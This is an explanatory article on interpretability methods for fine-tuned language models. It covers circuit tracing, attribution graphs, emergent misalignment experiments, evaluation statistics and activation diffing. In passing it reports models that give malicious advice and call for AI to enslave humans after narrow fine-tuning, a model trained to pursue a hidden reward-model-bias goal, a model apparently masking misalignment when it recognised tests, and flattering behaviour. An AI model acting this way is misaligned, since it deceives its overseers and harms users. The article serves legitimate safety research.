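# Explaining fine-tuned language models without a full circuit

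## Why a full circuit is often out of reach for a fine-tuned model

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. After a model's first, long training, companies and researchers usually fine-tune it before using it. They train it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as medical questions, polite refusals or computer code. The model then usually does what its developers wanted, but sometimes it also behaves in ways they didn't intend, and somebody has to find out what changed inside the network.

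Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal parts. Its most ambitious kind of explanation is a circuit, which describes the components and connections that together compute a behaviour, and the role of each. Researchers have worked out detailed circuits for a handful of narrow tasks, mostly in small models. The changes from fine-tuning that worry people are usually broader, such as a general readiness to give harmful advice, and circuits for these are much harder to find.

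### The parts of a language model

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

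Each layer contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately, and attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector at the current token and compares it with "key" vectors at that token and earlier ones. Positions whose keys match the query better get more weight. The head then takes "value" vectors from the positions with high weight and adds a transformed copy of them to the residual stream. Understanding a head therefore means knowing where it attends and what it copies.

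An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token. Much of interpretability rests on the idea that a direction, written as a vector of length one, can stand for a concept or tendency. The dot product measures how much of a direction an activation contains, and is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The projection is the part of the activation that lies along the direction, here 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting the projection from the activation leaves (0.8, −0.6), which contains nothing of that direction. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

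Fine-tuning continues training a model from its existing weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and adjusts them to make the new examples more probable. The base model is the model before this step, even if it was already a finished chat model, and the fine-tuned model is the model after it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the old weights and trains only an adapter, a small low-rank matrix added to a frozen weight matrix. Because the adapter is low-rank, it can change a layer's output along only a few directions.

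Activation patching is the basic experiment for finding out what each part of a model does. An analyst runs the model on one text and stores its activations, then runs it on a second text, replacing one activation with its stored value during the run. If the answer shifts towards the one the first text produced, that activation carries information the answer depends on. Ablation is a cruder method in which the analyst deletes a part's contribution or replaces it with an uninformative value, such as its average.

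### The circuit for indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The task has a simple solution, which is to collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

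They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John", and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Each sentence also had a partner on the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to". The partner keeps the grammar but removes the repetition that singles out one name.

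The team worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on the ordinary sentence, replaced one head's activation with its value from the partner sentence along chosen routes only, and measured how far the logit difference fell. On the direct route to the logits, most of the drop came from three heads in the last layers. At the final token, these heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to, so the team called them Name Mover Heads. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers simulated full attention to a name. That name was among the top five logits in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

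The next question was why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Path patching into their queries identified four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject). These attend from the final token to the second "John" and alter the Name Movers' queries to steer attention away from "John". They transmit both the name itself and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the greater effect. The position information comes from heads active at the second "John". Of these, Duplicate Token Heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction Heads rely on Previous Token Heads, which copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it. The Induction Heads then match against that information.

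Two more groups of heads fit the simple rule less well. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the model's score for the name they attend to. The team speculates that this makes the prediction less confident and so reduces the loss from mistakes in training. The researchers found Backup Name Mover Heads by accident. When they knocked out all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Any later experiment that removes part of a model could mislead in the same way, since the behaviour can survive the removal of a part that normally produces it.

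The finished circuit has 26 heads. When the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average over partner sentences, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. It did worse on a harder test, in which they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. Removing the worst sets produced a gap of 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. The researchers also kept all the MLPs intact, although knocking out every MLP after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task.

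More recently, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a different problem in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*: circuits for this task can fail to reproduce GPT-2 small's errors. They split the test sentences by whether the full model picked the right name, then measured how often the circuit made the same choice as the model in each group. The model erred on only 884 of 100,000 sentences, so an average over all sentences hides these cases almost completely. One circuit came from ACDC, an algorithm that deletes connections one at a time and keeps a deletion if the model's output distribution barely changes. In a follow-up experiment that replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, ACDC's circuits agreed with the model on 98.7% of the sentences it got right and 9.3% of those it got wrong. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuits gave the *correct* answer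 on the other 90.7% of the model's errors.

The 26-head circuit has the same problem, reproducing 15.2% of errors under the same kind of ablation. Using activations from partner sentences instead of averages raises this to 40.6% but lowers agreement on the correct answers to 91.2%. Zhang and colleagues also showed that causes of the missing errors can be found. When they added 63 head-and-position pairs to the circuit, error agreement on fresh sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss elsewhere. Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given, which the simple rule about names does not include. When the researchers replaced the content of the original object, such as "bone", with that of "snack", the extended circuit returned to the right name on 107 of 137 recovered errors.

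This result is a problem for people who study fine-tuned models. They usually start from something the model does wrong, and a circuit can pass the standard test while leaving out the influences that produce the wrong answers.

### What a broad disposition lacks

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a later study of the same task from 2026, gives reasons for choosing it that also explain why the tracing was possible. The answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and the templates vary along controlled dimensions. The model's small size also helped. With 144 heads, a team can patch each one in turn and inspect the results by eye.

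Emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data, offers almost none of this. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and declared that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) separates this unprompted behaviour from a better-known side effect of fine-tuning, in which a model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests.

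The first difficulty is the score that a circuit would have to explain. A misaligned answer may run to several paragraphs, and comparing the logits of two tokens, like "Mary" and "John", can't show whether it is misaligned. Researchers instead sample many answers and have a judge, usually another language model, grade them. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models, fine-tuned on medical, finance and sports data, each answered 168 questions from outside their training domain eight times. The shares of misaligned answers were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. A circuit would have to explain a shift in the probabilities of whole texts, most of which are still unobjectionable. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the measured rate also changes substantially when different judges or thresholds are used to re-score the same outputs.

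One can avoid sampling by fixing a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same question in advance, then measuring how much fine-tuning raises the likelihood of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* also did this, and the preference shifted toward the misaligned answer on at least 49 of 50 pairs for each of its three models. This gives a score whose change under patching can be measured. But the likelihood of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, each of which comes from its own computation. The answers in the fixed pairs also came from the medical model, so the score partly measures a preference for that model's phrasing.

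Finding a counterfactual is a harder problem, and probably the decisive one. In the sentence about Mary, changing three names removes the information that matters and little else. No such edit exists for "What should I do about my husband?", because nothing in the question calls for a bad answer; the cause is in the weights. The natural alternative is to run the same text through the fine-tuned model and the base model and compare them. This works, and most practical methods for fine-tuned models use some form of it, but the difference between the two models is far from minimal. Fine-tuning can alter every layer, and the changes include whatever the model learned about medicine or code along with whatever made it malicious.

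Size is the easiest condition to meet. Emergent misalignment appears across model families and scales, and even with rank-one adapters, the smallest possible, so an analyst can choose a small model to work on. But using a smaller model helps less than one would hope. When Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, one size up from the model they had studied, they again found a sparse set of heads acting directly on the logits, but some of these heads attended to neither name.

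One circuit might also not be enough. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, and a model can be badly misaligned on some evaluation questions and much less so on others. A mechanism traced on one question may therefore explain little about the model's answer to another.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced the attribution graph, the most serious attempt to trace circuits in large models without a handmade counterfactual. MLP neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron takes part in many unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, that imitates their outputs using a much larger number of "features". Only about a hundred features are active at any one token, and many of them match a concept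 that a person can recognise, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers replace the MLPs with the features, add an error term wherever the imitation falls short, and freeze the attention patterns as they were in the original run. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, and each contribution can be drawn as an arrow in a graph. The researchers prune whatever has little influence on one chosen output token. The pruned graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by suppressing or boosting features in that model.

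In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas on the way to "Austin", and when the team swapped in features for California, it answered "Sacramento". They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism.

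Frozen attention accounts for some of the failures. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph for the answer "B" showed only that information had come from the token "B". It could not explain why the model attended to that option rather than the others, because the method holds attention fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly filled this gap a few months later. An attention score is a dot product between a query and a key, so writing both as sums of features splits the score into contributions from pairs of features. In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the text of option B. The team could not establish how the model computes that feature, because error terms obscured its inputs. Their method also does not automatically explain why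 a head did not attend to other positions. The Chinese-led project OpenMOSS has since built graphs that also replace attention with an interpretable substitute, and Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, offers them for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

Other limits affect fine-tuned models more directly. A graph shows only active features, so it misses a feature that is inactive because it was suppressed, and in a model that no longer answers carefully, that feature may be the important one. Ameisen and colleagues note that even after pruning, a graph for one token in one text often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from five organisations, compare the graphs to execution traces. The graphs can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. General algorithms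 tend to emerge when many related prompts are studied together, and the review leaves merging graphs automatically to future work. Explaining every token of a single misaligned 200-token answer would take 200 graphs.

Tracing circuits is getting easier. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that raw MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders. Analysts may therefore be able to skip the work of training transcoders. About a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. However, this is another task where the answer is a single token.

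### Fine-tuned models that researchers did trace

Circuits can still be useful for explaining fine-tuned models. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, in which a text states which object is in which box and the model must name the object in a given box. Models fine-tuned on mathematics do this better than the base model. The researchers found that largely the same circuit performs the task before and after fine-tuning, by tracking the position of the correct object. By copying activations from the fine-tuned models into the base model, they traced the improvement mainly to better handling of that positional information. The task has a short answer and easy counterfactuals, and the base model could already do it, so the team had a working circuit to compare against.

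*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) examined mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning greatly improved performance. The circuits kept mostly the same components, but the connections between them changed considerably. A circuit found before fine-tuning may therefore not survive intact when the model learns something new.

Jain and colleagues made a more general claim in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). They found that fine-tuning small models on synthetic tasks rarely altered the underlying abilities. The models mostly learned a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and an ability that seemed to have vanished came back after a little further training. If this holds more widely, it would help anyone who compares a model before and after fine-tuning, because the change they need to find would be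 small even in a large network. However, results from synthetic tasks are weak evidence about a chat model's character.

The case closest to emergent misalignment comes from Lindsey and colleagues. They examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden goal, which was to satisfy the known biases of reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. The model learned to act on biases such as adding chocolate to every recipe and following each poem with a verse about the poem. The team trained a new transcoder on this model and found a feature for the biases. It was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the dialogue format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. Most of the support for adding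 chocolate, however, came through pathways that bypassed the bias features, so fine-tuning had apparently built in a direct tendency to add it alongside the general goal.

This trace succeeded under favourable conditions. The researchers knew the hidden goal. The model had read documents describing the biases, which gave the concept its own recognisable feature, and the unwanted behaviour began at a specific token, such as the "And" that opens the extra verse. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a "very significant" chance that their method would miss an important safety-relevant computation.

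### Whether to attempt a trace

An analyst with a misbehaving fine-tuned model can answer a few questions before committing to a circuit.

- Does the behaviour turn on one token? Long answers sometimes have a point at which they tip. If the base and the fine-tuned model assign very different probabilities to the next token after the same text, a trace can start there. Its result covers that token, and a claim about the whole disposition needs other evidence.
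- Is there a prompt that differs by a word or two and does not produce the behaviour? Without one, the base model has to serve as the comparison.
- Could the base model already do the task? Then it makes sense to trace the circuit there, where the behaviour may be cleaner, and to patch activations between the two models.
- Does a trained transcoder exist for this model, and does it cope with the prompts in question? A few trial graphs will show whether error terms swamp everything else.
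- Are there enough bad answers to test a circuit on them separately? A circuit that reproduces only the good ones explains the wrong thing.
- Would something less than a circuit do? To detect a tendency or suppress it, an analyst may only need the direction in activation space that carries it. The steps by which the model computes that direction matter when the decision at hand depends on them, and often it does not.

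## Deciding what to claim and how to measure it

An analyst who does without a circuit can still say a good deal about a part of a model, whether that part is a direction, an attention head or a set of weights. Most of it falls under five claims, ordered here from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The information is readable in the part's activations.
2. Adding the part produces the behaviour.
3. Removing the part stops the behaviour.
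4. The effect is specific to that behaviour.
5. The part plays a stated role in the computation.

Researchers can easily slip from one claim to a stronger one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that readers could interpret roughly half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supports. The problem is often the wording. For example, researchers patch an activation, see the output change and write that the part "encodes" a concept. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, and they don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

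### What each claim needs

To show that information is readable, an analyst trains a probe, a simple classifier that uses an activation to predict something such as whether an answer is misaligned. High accuracy on new prompts shows that the information is there, but a layer can carry information that no later layer uses. It helps to try a probe on the base model too, using the same texts. If it works equally well, the information was there before fine-tuning and can't by itself explain the change.

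A part is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it makes the behaviour appear. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this with a subspace taken from the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as released, before any harmful fine-tuning. Adding the subspace to that same model at increasing strengths produced misaligned answers 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of equal length produced none. The subspace can therefore cause the behaviour. A fine-tuned model might still produce it through a different mechanism, since a strong intervention can force an outcome that normally has another cause.

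*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses "sufficient" in a stricter sense. To test for it, the analyst overwrites everything outside the part with reference values and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Nadaf tested the subspace with the rest of the model intact, so its success doesn't show whether it would pass this stricter test.

For necessity, the survey gives a simple score:

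necessity = 1 − (average score with the part removed ÷ average score of the full model)

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports the numbers needed to calculate necessity. In each of three fine-tuned models, the researchers picked five attention heads and replaced their contributions with the base model's. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model, a necessity of 0.75, and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, a necessity of 0.41.

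Whether a part is necessary also depends on when it is removed. When Nadaf removed the subspace throughout fine-tuning, the misaligned rate fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing it from an already fine-tuned model reduced misalignment by only 36%. Either the finished model had other ways to express the behaviour or the later removal was a weaker operation, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If the behaviour survives a removal, the part may still have been involved, because other parts may have taken over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small.

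Joshi and colleagues object that necessity is a claim about a particular case, that this answer would have been harmless without that part. An ablation averaged over many prompts doesn't establish that. It does support the weaker claim that removing the part lowers the rate of harmful answers on prompts like these, which is usually what an analyst needs.

A specific effect leaves other behaviours unchanged. Barez and colleagues measure specificity by dividing the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and a list of control behaviours. If an ablation lowers misalignment by 20 points, mathematics accuracy by 3 and refusals by 2, specificity is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8. The score depends on the list, so an analyst who includes only behaviours that the ablation is unlikely to affect will get a value near 1. The obvious control for emergent misalignment is the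 narrow behaviour in the training data. In Nadaf's experiment, this behaviour disappeared along with the broad misalignment, so the result does not show that the subspace carries only the broad kind. However, the experiment used the same alignment scores to measure the narrow behaviour, so this control is a poor independent check.

The fifth claim is about what the part reads from earlier layers, what it computes, and which later parts use the result. "These heads copy the name they attend to" is an example. An analyst can test the other four claims by measuring or changing the part's activation and watching the model's answers, without knowing what happens inside the part. Only the fifth requires tracing, which means following the connections into and out of the part.

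### Two ways to score a diffuse behaviour

Claims two to four all need a score for the behaviour, usually the judged rate, which is the share of answers counted as misaligned using a judge model's scores. The judge rates each free-form answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from counting as misaligned. The judge's instructions can be very short. Those printed in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) consist of a few words on the two ends of each scale and a request for a number.

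The percentage depends heavily on which questions are used. For the finance model, it was 50.7% on nine prompts and 34.5% on the larger set of 168. The nine prompts came from a benchmark that kept only questions to which the medical model had given both a good and a bad answer, and this selection probably explains part of the gap.

The cut-off also affects the size of a measured change. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) re-scored the same answers at several cut-offs to measure how much a further stage of training had reduced misalignment. The average reduction was 1.6 points with a cut-off of 20 and 6.7 points with a cut-off of 40, although at least 96% of the runs showed a reduction at every cut-off. Judges differ in how they use their scales. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of answers a score of 0 or 10 and Claude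 Haiku 4.5 only 39%, though the two ranked the answers in a broadly similar order. The rate also depends on which answers are counted. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* counts refusals when refusing is the right response and leaves them out when the test compares an answer's content with a reference. It is therefore best to compare a judged rate only with rates from the same questions, judge and rules.

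The alternative is the log-probability margin between a fixed bad answer and a fixed good one. The analyst feeds each answer to the model and reads off the probability p that the model gives to every token, given the question and the tokens before it. For an answer of n tokens:

q(answer) = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

margin = q(bad answer) − q(good answer)

shift = margin of the fine-tuned model − margin of the base model

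*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* uses this version, which averages over tokens. Nadaf adds up the logarithms without dividing by n and pairs answers of similar length. An invented example with very short answers shows why the lengths matter:

| Model | Token probabilities, bad answer | Token probabilities, good answer | Margin, averaged | Margin, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | −1.19 | −1.61 |
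| Fine-tuned | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | −0.22 | +0.41 |

For the base model, the log probability per token averages (log 0.2 + log 0.1) ÷ 2 = −1.96 for the bad answer and −0.77 for the good one, a margin of −1.19. Fine-tuning raises this averaged margin by 0.97 to −0.22, which still favours the good answer. The summed margin now favours the bad answer, since the whole bad answer has a probability of 0.12 and the whole good answer 0.08. The two measures disagree because the bad answer has fewer tokens, and each extra token makes an answer less probable.

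The margin suits the early stages of an investigation. It gives a graded result for every prompt and has a gradient, so an analyst can calculate how a small change to the weights would affect it. It also registers changes too small to show up in sampled answers. Nadaf's base model produced no misaligned answer in 400 attempts, so a judged rate could not detect such changes there. However, the margin has no value that marks the absence of the behaviour, so the necessity score fails on it. Base replacement of three heads took the medical model's average margin from −0.009 to −0.066, which gives a meaningless necessity score of −6.3. Analysts should report differences in margin instead.

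The two scores can disagree. Betley and colleagues found that insecure code causes much less broad misalignment when the training data presents it as teaching material. Nadaf calculated that the first training step on plain insecure code would raise the margin more than the first step on the educational version in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. After 375 steps, however, a judge rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned for the models trained on plain insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. Nadaf relies on the margin here because the rates are so low. But the difference in the margin was only about 7% of the movement that both datasets shared, so it may be too small to affect what the model writes.

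In another of Nadaf's experiments, the log-probabilities that make up the margin would have been misleading on their own. Fine-tuning on harmful data from four domains raised the summed log-probability of the fixed bad answers by 128.2, and fine-tuning on harmless data of the same amount and variety raised it by 115.2. But the judge found 26.9% of answers misaligned after the harmful data and 1.0% after the harmless data. Almost any fine-tuning can make a given text more probable, including the good answers, so a rise for the bad answers alone is little evidence of misalignment. The margin also covers only the chosen answers, so it may not change when a model turns bad in some new way. A claim about what a model does therefore needs a judged rate, even if the margin helped to find the part responsible.

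### Setting up the comparison

The base model has to be the exact checkpoint that fine-tuning started from, and both models should receive identical tokens, including the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's). If only one run had a system prompt, the prompt's effect would look like an effect of fine-tuning.

Comparison with a second model, fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind, helps separate the effects of the bad content from those of fine-tuning in general. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* included a model trained on sound medical advice. Replacing the medical model's five heads in that model moved its average margin only from −0.151 to −0.147. The harmless data should match the harmful data in response length as well as topic. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found that a few good examples seemed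 to undo misalignment almost at once. Most of that effect came from differences in response length, and once they had matched the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

The prompts used to find a part of a model can't also be used to test it. The head study ranked 368 heads in each model on 50 prompts, used ten more for intermediate checks and kept nine for the final test. Even if the heads differ only by chance, the top five will look better than the rest on the prompts used to rank them.

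Removing any part of a network disturbs it, so an ablation needs a matched random control. The study repeated its replacement with ten random sets of heads per model, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set. In the medical model, random sets lowered the misaligned rate from 38.9% to 33.5% on average, about a third of the drop that the chosen heads produced. In every model, the chosen set lowered the rate more than all ten random sets did. A set would rank first out of eleven by chance one time in eleven, so the evidence also depends on the size of the gap between chosen and random sets. That gap was 42.8 percentage points for the finance model and only 10.6 for the medical model.

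For directions and subspaces, a random control of equal size can be too easy to beat. The residual stream of Nadaf's model has 5,120 dimensions, so a few random directions will usually contain almost none of the activation, and removing them changes little. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, matched their random ablation for coherence instead. Removing the fine-tuned model's own persona direction cut misalignment from about 21% to 10%, while the random ablation left it near 22%. As a harder control, they also removed a meaningful but wrong direction, taken from a model with different harmful training, and the behaviour remained.

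### Why the prompt is the unit

The final test in the head study sampled 16 answers to each of nine prompts, or 144 per condition. A measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 144)) if the answers were independent, but answers to the same prompt resemble one another. For example, one of Nadaf's fine-tuned models never gave misaligned answers to some questions but gave them almost half the time to others.

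Suppose that four of the nine prompts draw bad answers 90% of the time, four draw them 10% of the time and one 50%. The average is 50%, but it now depends mostly on which nine prompts the researchers happened to choose. The standard formula for the effective number of data points is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of answers, m the number per prompt and ρ the share of the variance that lies between prompts. Here the variance between prompts is 8 × 0.4² ÷ 9 = 0.142 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so ρ is 0.57. The 144 answers are worth about 15 independent ones, and the uncertainty is 25 points either way. Drawing 100 answers per prompt would raise the effective number only to about 16. One answer to each of 144 different prompts would be worth the full 144.

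Comparing two conditions on the same prompts cancels part of the variation between prompts, because a prompt that draws many bad answers in one condition also does so in the other. The intervention may still work better on some prompts than on others. The study accounted for this with a bootstrap. Each of 10,000 rounds drew nine prompts at random with repeats allowed, kept all 16 answers to each, and recalculated the difference. The finance model's drop of 38.2 points had a 95% interval from 25.7 to 50.0. Such intervals tend to be too narrow with so few prompts.

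Whether a result is statistically significant can depend on the unit of analysis. In one of Nadaf's weaker experiments, the p-value was 0.033 when calculated over individual test items and 0.052 when calculated over groups of related prompts.

### Grading the whole explanation

Barez and colleagues propose grading explanations on five dimensions. Causal validity covers necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Attribution faithfulness is the agreement between a method's importance scores for parts of the model and the measured effects of intervening on those parts. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the parts account for; one measure is the share of prompts on which the intervention has more than a minimal effect. Stability means that the finding holds under new random seeds, other settings and paraphrased prompts. An explanation passes the test for human interpretability if people predict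 or repair the model better with it than without it.

By these standards, the five-head result is strongest on causal validity. It is incomplete, since the medical model still gave misaligned answers 22.9% of the time. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models, which is evidence of stability, but each dataset had only one training run. The study ranked heads by how far each moved the activations towards a misalignment direction and then tested the five together, so it is unclear whether the ranking matches each head's effect on the answers. The study also did not test whether the result helps people.

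The survey acknowledges that the framework's thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies. It also reports that a circuit typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, so even successful traces are usually partial.

### Whether partial explanations are enough

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now measures progress by "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that stand in for a longer-term goal. Its main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that showed no misalignment on Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this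 awareness, calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, its misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%. They were able to do this with only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

The team also draws on its own disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features. It spent much of 2024 on them and for months measured only how accurately they reconstructed the activations. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he learned much more once the team tried the autoencoders on actual tasks. They were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods beat them when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

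Leo Gao is a prominent advocate of the opposite view, which Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability. They summarise it as the view that partial understanding cannot guarantee the safety of future systems, because only a full account can rule out hidden failures or deception. Gao (2025) proposes working towards a full account in measurable steps, starting with loose tests of features and circuits and tightening them as methods improve. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, makes a broader case for theory, comparing AI research without it to structural engineering without models of wind shear. But he concedes that he could not yet point to a safety success from interpretability. He notes that, as far as the public knows, OpenAI found and fixed GPT-4o's excessive flattery without analysing circuits or activations.

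Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on a proxy task is informative only if the task picks out something that also matters beyond the conditions tested. They cite evidence that probes built on sparse autoencoders fail when the data changes. Google DeepMind takes much the same finding as support for proxy tasks, because the team had expected such probes to cope better with new data and a proxy task showed that they mostly did not. The team accepts that a proxy can mislead, as with a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, and therefore recommends testing on different data. It also grants that ambitious work may yet succeed, but wants to judge that work by its practical results too.

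The Sonnet example favours the pragmatists because the question was whether a reported misalignment rate of zero was wrong. A steering vector could show that it was, provided the vector had not created the misalignment itself, which a comparison with random vectors can check. It could not show that 8% was all the misalignment there was. An analyst who wants to find or reduce a known tendency in a fine-tuned model can work with the first four claims. Certifying that the model has no other harmful tendency would require something close to what Gao wants, and he says current tools fall far short of it.

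## Comparing average activations before and after fine-tuning

An analyst may have a fine-tuned model and its base model but not the training data or a clear idea of which behaviour to look for. A simple way to start is to run both models on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. This is a basic form of model diffing, the study of what changes inside a model during fine-tuning.

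In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that it hardly matters which text is used to compare the activations. For example, after a model is fine-tuned on documents about baking, its activations shift in a direction related to baking even on the first words of an unrelated web page. They call their method for finding and reading this shift the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

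### Computing the difference

The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through both models. They recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each sample, subtracted the base model's from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the results separately for each position:

difference at position j = average over all texts of (fine-tuned activation at j − base activation at j)

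In an invented example with three texts and activations of two entries, the subtraction gives (0.5, 1.1), (−0.6, 0.9) and (0.1, 1.0), which average to (0, 1). The first entry varies with the text and cancels out, while the second keeps the shift that fine-tuning added on every text. A token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the models need to process only the first five tokens of each text, which takes little compute.

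Minder and colleagues also tried other positions and layers. Positions up to the 128th still carried information about the training, but generally less. In two small models, deeper layers gave more relevant words, but the middle layer worked best when they added the difference back to change what the model wrote.

### Reading the difference as words

The logit lens is the simplest way to translate a vector into words. A model produces its logits by normalising the last layer's residual stream and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same two steps to the difference, as if it had come from the last layer. The highest-ranked tokens are those whose vectors have the largest dot products with the normalised difference.

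This shortcut can go wrong in the middle of a network. As Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, explain, nothing forces a middle layer to store a concept along the same direction as the last layer, and the layers in between can rotate and mix what they receive. If they turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), the logit lens looks up the tokens for (1, 0) and returns the wrong words. The more recent Jacobian lens corrects for this with a matrix J, which describes how a small change at the middle layer alters the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. With W for the unembedding matrix:

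logit lens scores = W × normalised (difference)

Jacobian lens scores = W × normalised (J × difference)

Because J is an average, it captures a direction's typical effect and can be wrong for any particular text.

Minder and colleagues got their best word lists from Patchscope, which uses the fine-tuned model itself to put the difference into words. They give the model an "identity prompt": "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?". They then replace the activation at the question mark with the difference and record which tokens the model predicts next. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to name whatever the inserted vector resembles.

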